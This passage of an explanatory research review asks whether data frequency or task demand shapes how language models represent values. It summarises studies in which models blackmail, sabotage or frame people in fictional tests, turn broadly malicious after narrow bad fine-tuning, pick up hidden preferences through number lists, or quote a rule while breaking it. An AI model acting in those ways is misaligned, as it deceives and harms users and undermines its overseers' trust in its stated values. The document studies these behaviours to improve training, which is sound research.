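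Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a model with 3 million parameters and looked for the main patterns in the results. The strongest pattern accounted for over 95% of the variance. It was similar for all heads and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second pattern accounted for less than 2%, but it separated the induction heads and the heads that feed them from all the others. It also separated word endings in the text from tokens that a model can predict by copying. They had excluded common pairs from their definition of copying, so pair frequency alone cannot explain the second separation. The same heads stood out in all four training runs.

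These are correlations, but Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used them to choose changes to the training data. Giving more weight to the tokens associated with copying in the second pattern made the induction heads and their supporting heads form earlier. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the heads or prevented them from forming. This result agrees with the Pythia experiments, which used a different method and model.

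Wang and Murfet also trained small transformers to recognize balanced brackets. Two algorithms fitted the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Changing how often certain strings appeared changed the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. Frequency can therefore influence which computation a model learns when two meet a task's demands equally well.

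### Indirect effects and properties that every document shares

An example's influence can change during training. Lee and colleagues trained a simple network on the properties of animals and plants. At first, the example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it harder to learn about sparrows. Briefly removing an example did the most damage when its estimated influence was at its peak. A single score calculated from the finished model would not show these changes. This is one reason to calculate influence while a mechanism is forming, as Chen and colleagues did.

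Even within that window, the score for an induction head covers only direct effects on the head's own weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes how the small model that Baker and colleagues studied learned common pairs first, then developed previous-token heads, then induction heads. A document that strengthens a previous-token head can therefore help an induction head form later without scoring highly for that induction head. Other heads can also compensate. When Chen and colleagues intervened on the largest Pythia model, some heads lost much of their induction behaviour while others gained it. The calculation by Ruis and colleagues has a similar gap, since it includes only the MLP weights and would miss a document that mainly affected attention.

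Removing many documents can have a different effect from the sum of their individual scores. If a hundred documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, but deleting them all would remove the fact from the model.

These problems would also affect tracing the separable digits in number embeddings to training examples. One could use a probe's accuracy, or a smooth substitute for it, as $f$ and restrict the calculation to the embeddings of numbers. But documents without numbers barely affect those embeddings, so documents with numbers would rank highest whichever explanation was correct. It would be more useful to compare different kinds of documents that contain numbers, such as financial accounts with correct totals and articles full of round estimates.

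Such a ranking could not measure the effect of base ten, because influence scores compare training documents with one another and nearly every document with numbers uses base ten. To learn what the waves would look like without decimal notation, researchers would have to train a model on text that uses a different number notation.

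## Choosing data to shape a model's values

Companies that train language models want them to be honest, to refuse to help with crimes and to accept correction. Here, a model's values are its tendencies to choose some actions over others, which it acquires in training. If the way a model represents a value depends on how often related text appears, developers should change how much of each kind of text is in the training data, but if it depends on what the training task requires, they should change what the model has to predict or which answers earn a reward.

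The two explanations also differ on how much data it should take to change a model's values. If frequency determines what a model represents, a few hundred examples should have little effect compared with hundreds of millions of tokens. If task demand does, those examples could have a large effect, provided they are the only ones on which having the value changes the loss.

### Adding text about AI that behaves well

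Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced the text about AI, roughly 9% of the total, with other text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of generated documents in which an AI faces a choice. The AI takes the harmful option in one model's documents and the acceptable option in the other's.

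The researchers then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and gave it thousands of such choices. The generated documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option, in percent:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
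| Harmful AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The effect of the good examples survived post-training on more than two million conversations. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The harmful examples had no such lasting effect, and after post-training the model trained on them chose harmful options less often than the ordinary model.

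The amount of added text mattered less than one might expect. Adding about a tenth as much text in the last 1% of pretraining gave a harmful-choice rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining. Each condition used only one random start, so the two-point difference could easily be noise.

The experiment changed both counts and demand, the two factors in the two-by-two design, so what looks like a frequency effect could also reflect demand. The added documents often explain why the AI rejects the other option, so a model that can tell which option is acceptable will predict them better. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options but did not look for a representation behind them.

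OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test of the same documents. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained it on 340 million tokens about either well-behaved or harmful AI. They then trained each version to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the two versions still differed in the expected direction, but by less. On most tests that resembled real conversations, they scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a version trained on neither set. On tests of the model acting as an agent, all three had similar average scores.

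One possible reason is that either kind of document makes the model give more weight to safety. In that case, the amount of text about safety would matter more than how the AI in the text behaves. There may also have been too few documents, or too much later training, for the effect to last.

### When only a few examples separate two motives

Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, in which developers can add documents about the values they want. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much later training data it takes to override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares the work out fairly or by hiring whoever is cheapest. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on generated documents about an AI with one of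 these motives.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same crew. On test voyages where the motives lead to different crews, the version of the largest model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the AI hires the cheapest crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the charter reduced how often the model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

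The task-demand explanation accounts for this well. In 98% of the assignments, a model that follows the charter and one that saves money give the same answer and have the same loss, so those examples cannot favour either motive, however many there are. Only the other 164 fine-tuning examples reward one motive over the other.

A defender of the frequency explanation could still count only the fine-tuning examples where the motives disagree, all of which favour the cheapest crew. These examples also came last in training and had the same form as the test, while the 190 million tokens were mostly descriptions. To separate the effects of frequency, order and form, an experimenter could place the 164 assignments among the earlier documents or present them as news reports.

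The model that no longer acted on the documents could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew. A developer who checked only the model's recall of the charter and its statements about it would have missed the change in behavior.

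Midtraining was also a weak substitute for examples of a rule. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions. Most of these comparisons used only one random seed, and developers may have better methods than the public ones that Baines and colleagues used.

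### Toxic text and missing knowledge

If frequency determines how clearly a model represents something, removing text that shows an unwanted behaviour could leave the model with a poor representation of that behaviour, which would make it harder to suppress. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with insults and abuse. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total.

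Linear probes on the model with the most 4chan text were on average about one percentage point better at recognizing toxic sentences than probes on the model with none. The difference is small, but more of the attention heads in the first model were especially good at the task. These are the heads that matter for steering, which shifts a model's hidden states along a chosen direction while it writes. Li and colleagues used the probes to find directions in 30 heads and pushed away from toxicity with three different strengths. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100, and the loss is on ordinary text:

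| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model was with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability to predict text. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering began to rise again.

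Li and colleagues explain the advantage by entanglement. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$\max_{j\neq i} |v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

A feature's entanglement is high when pushing along its direction also changes some other feature. In a small transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers made it more common. This supports the idea that frequency affects how cleanly a model represents a feature.

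The experiment with 4chan is harder to interpret. Forum posts differ from web pages in grammar, length and subject as well as in toxicity, and adding them increased the total amount of text. Adding the same number of polite forum posts to another model's training data would have been a useful control. When more of the text is toxic, recognizing toxicity also becomes more useful for predicting the next words, so the experiment increased task demand along with frequency.

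Removing text makes more sense when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents with knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models had much less of this knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

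Technical facts are good targets for data filtering because a model can hardly work them out from unrelated text, and its recall of them depends on having seen them often enough. A tendency to deceive has many more sources, including novels, political reporting and poker guides. It may survive the removal of the obvious examples, just as models learned some grammatical constructions from indirect evidence. Even for knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

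### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

A model can also learn things from a document that a count of its contents would miss. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" more often than it had before fine-tuning.

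In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined when this happens. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. Its rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use. When the preference was for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% after training at rank 32. The effect was weak or absent at low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. When they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers at rank 32.

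The effect is therefore fragile, at least in models with public weights, and may not occur in pretraining, which adjusts every weight. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in some of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

The word "wolf" never appears in the training data, yet the preference must have left some trace in the digits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds much of the trace in a few tokens. In sequences from a teacher that loves owls, five tokens on average account for about 67% of the difference in likelihood between a biased and a neutral prompt. The frequencies do contain the information, but nobody inspecting the content would know which tokens to count. Rewriting the text does not necessarily stop the transfer either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which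 traits passed through faithful paraphrases and even through text that contradicted them.

Learning to predict a teacher's digits can give a model the teacher's liking for wolves. Nief and colleagues suggest that the correction reproduces the digits by reproducing the bias that shaped them. On this account, the preference forms because it is an easy way to lower the loss on numbers.

### The same text with two different teachers

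Fine-tuning on a teacher's output cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the teacher, because the teacher wrote the text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a version of distillation in which the text can come from another model. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in that text.

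They made one copy of Qwen3-14B give harmful answers as a medical tutor and another write harmful summaries about sports. Each copy then taught students, using text from either copy. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that the students gave, averaged over four kinds of request:

| Teacher | Text from the medical tutor | Text from the sports summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | 52.8 | 51.7 |
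| Sports summarizer | 12.8 | 16.4 |

The results depended heavily on the teacher and little on the source of the text. Part of the gap between the teachers comes from the test, in which three of the four kinds of request involved medicine or tutoring. But the students also misbehaved in similar areas to their own teacher, whichever copy had written the text.

This comes close to holding the text fixed while changing what training requires. It does not hold every frequency fixed, however. If the teacher gives token $x$ the probability $T(x)$ and the student gives it $S(x)$, the student's loss at each position is

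$$\sum_x T(x)\ln\frac{T(x)}{S(x)} = -\sum_x T(x)\ln S(x) + \text{a constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the student's average loss on next tokens drawn from the teacher's probabilities. Changing the teacher therefore changes the next-token frequencies that the student is trained to match, even when the input text stays the same.

The text also affected how much of the teacher's behaviour the student learned, and so Askin and colleagues describe it as a gate. After distillation on varied everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Distillation on mathematics problems led to a rate of 31.8%, despite using more than six times as many examples per pass.

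### From bad advice to a bad character

A narrow change in data can also have a broad effect when nothing is hidden. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

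Wang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components to GPT-4o. They looked for components that became more active after the bad fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the leading candidates. One component, which they call the toxic persona, had an especially strong effect. Adding it to the original model made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes a component that had become less active in the misaligned models. Restoring its activity brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1%.

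Task demand offers a simple explanation for why the effect is broad. A model fine-tuned to give bad answers on one subject could learn a separate rule for that subject, but it already represents a kind of character who gives bad answers on every subject. Making that character more active lowers the loss with a small change to the weights. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each one, so this training included no set of example answers whose frequencies the model could learn.

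Frequency may still explain why the character was available. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. Novels and forums contain many unpleasant people whose bad traits occur together, and either frequency or task demand could explain why a model represents them as a type. Nobody retrained GPT-4o on text without such people, so the component's origin remains unknown.

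Tice and colleagues found that more pretraining text about well-behaved AI did not protect models from the effect. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better, and about 200 of them were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. This is far less data than we would expect from simply counting good and bad examples.

To find out where bad behaviour spreads, Askin and colleagues trained a model to misbehave on one combination of topic and task at a time, using three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing and summarizing). The misbehaviour spread more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. Someone judging by shared vocabulary would have expected the opposite, because requests for medical advice share more words with requests for medical summaries than with requests for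 sports advice.

Pretraining frequency had an effect in some cases in a further experiment by Askin and colleagues, who pretrained small models on an artificial language in which every task has two permitted answers. They labelled one answer good and the other bad, trained the models to give good answers, and then fine-tuned them on bad answers in one setting. Raising the share of bad answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread of bad answers from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but the spread stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. The experiment controls frequency unusually well, but it measures the models' answers rather than their representations.

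### Changing the instruction but not the response

Developers sometimes have data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that developers can reduce the habit by changing only the instruction before each response. In a simple example, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish mathematics answers written in capital letters, and the model applied both habits to other questions. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out during testing, the model usually answered in English but still often used capitals.

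They used the same method against emergent misalignment. When they placed an instruction describing the model as malicious and evil before examples of insecure code, the model gave far fewer harmful answers to other questions, though it still learned to write insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so the model has less reason to change. The loss pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.001, and the instruction raises this to 0.99. The push then falls from 0.999 to 0.01, about a hundredth of its original size, even though the responses contain the same number of Spanish words.

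The words added by the instruction do not explain the effect on their own, because a similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not prevent misalignment. A two-stage experiment controlled for this more tightly. The researchers first taught a model that Alice answers in capitals and Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on such an association worked after the model had learned it, but not before. The counts in the second stage were the same in both cases, and only the model's ability to predict the responses differed.

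This is the best evidence so far that token counts in the fine-tuning data do not determine which habits a model adopts. Frequency could still explain the result in a more elaborate way, if the model learns how often Spanish follows a request for Spanish. Some of the bad behaviour can still be triggered. The instruction "You write insecure code" brought out broader misalignment in the treated models, although they had never seen that instruction in training. The method seems to change when a model uses a representation more than whether it has one.

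### Examples with and without reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without such reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time.

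They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resists the temptation, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training the model on them. The AI did nothing wrong in these examples either, but it discussed its reasons more often. The rate fell to about 3%. The result was similar when the researchers limited each set to 8,000 examples, so the number of good actions cannot explain the difference.

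In another set, which was less like the tests, a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, bringing the rate to about 1%. To prepare the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

Task demand is a natural explanation. To predict a choice together with a good argument for it, a model has to represent the considerations that decide the matter, which also apply in new situations. However, responses with reasons contain more words about honesty, harm and duty, so ethical language also became more frequent. An experimenter could test this by swapping the reasons between examples, which would keep the words the same but stop the reasons from helping to predict the choices. If this version worked just as well, ethical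 vocabulary would be enough to produce the effect.

Kutasov and colleagues also report a result that mirrors inoculation. Training on well-behaved responses was more effective when an instruction to be ruthless came before them. The good response is more surprising after such an instruction, so training should push the model more strongly toward it.

Finally, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result seems to conflict with this, perhaps because its reinforcement learning rewarded only correct solutions, while the reinforcement learning here rewarded harmless behaviour. Later training may preserve values that help earn its reward and let others fade. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda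 (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, likewise trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its supposed traits and then on conversations that showed them. They credit the conversations with making the traits robust. In a post about reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, OpenAI reports that adding a small share of such training to a mostly standard mixture improved behaviour more broadly.

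### An experiment on honesty

None of these studies separates the effect of training-data frequency from that of task demand on how a model represents a value. Most measure only behaviour, and those that examine a model's internals do not vary the two causes independently. Honesty would be a good test case because an experimenter can define it without relying on particular words.

The experiment could use a program to generate short stories and add them to ordinary pretraining text. In one, Mara watches someone put a key in either a red box or a blue one. After she leaves, someone may move the key to the other box. Tom then asks her where it is, and she names a box. She is honest if she names the box where she last saw the key, even if it is no longer there. In the ending, Tom learns what Mara had seen and either lends her his bicycle or refuses. The program would choose each event at random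 with equal probability, and would use hundreds of other settings so that the results do not depend on boxes or colours.

The experimenter creates a demand by making the ending depend on Mara's honesty, and removes it by assigning the same endings to stories at random. In both versions, knowing only what she saw or only what she said does not help predict the ending. The counts of single words and word pairs are therefore the same in both versions, apart from chance, and only the combination of the two facts with the ending differs. A model that tracks honesty can reduce its loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats at each ending that depends on it.

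To raise the frequency without adding demand, the experimenter includes nine times as many further stories that stop after Mara's answer. Each story also contains a general remark about lying or honesty that does not reveal what Mara did, so words such as "lie" and "trust" become more common as well. Models without these extra stories read the same amount of text on unrelated subjects. This gives four models:

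| | Endings assigned at random | Endings depend on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Few stories** | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| **Few stories plus many without endings** | Model 3 | Model 4 |

Models 2 and 4 have the same number of endings that reward tracking honesty. Training each of the four models from three random starts would take twelve runs.

The main measurement would be a linear probe on the hidden state just after Mara's answer, trained to classify whether she was honest and tested on settings absent from its training data. Because the key moves at random, her honesty is unrelated to whether her answer is true, and a second probe for truth would show whether the model represents the two separately. Untrained models would provide a baseline. The researchers should also measure how much variance the honesty direction explains and how much it overlaps with the directions for truth and for pleasant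 language.

If the probe works much better in model 3 than in model 1, and about equally well in models 1 and 2, the result supports frequency. If the results for models 2 and 3 are reversed, it supports task demand. Model 4 shows whether the two causes reinforce each other. For example, many stories without endings might teach the model to keep track of who saw what, which would make honesty easier to learn from the few stories that require it.

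Frequency may explain some properties of the representation and task demand others. Pairs of words contain no information about Mara's honesty in these stories, so task demand will probably determine whether a probe can read it. Frequency is more likely to affect the embeddings of words like "lie", which the researchers could compare separately. Ordinary text also contains many lies with consequences, so the probe may already work almost perfectly in model 1. If it does, only variance and entanglement can still show a difference.

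Causal interventions would test whether the models use what the probe finds. In models 2 and 4, replacing the honesty part of the hidden state with the same part from another story should reverse the predicted ending. The replacement should have no such effect in the other two models, since their endings are random.

A model that recognizes lies need not be honest itself, because a good liar also has to keep track of what other people believe. The researchers would therefore give all four models the same brief training as assistants, then ask them questions where a false answer would please the user. They could also steer each model along its honesty direction, as Li and colleagues did with toxicity, and compare how much the models' answers improve for the same increase in loss on ordinary text.

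To test honesty more directly, the researchers could make two copies of each of the four assistants and give both the same questions. They would reward one copy for answers that match the text it was just given, and give the other the same number of rewards at random. If only the first copy became more honest, and the improvement was about equal for all four assistants, developers would do better to change what they reward than to add more stories about honest people. If the assistants trained on more stories improved more, the amount of text would matter too.
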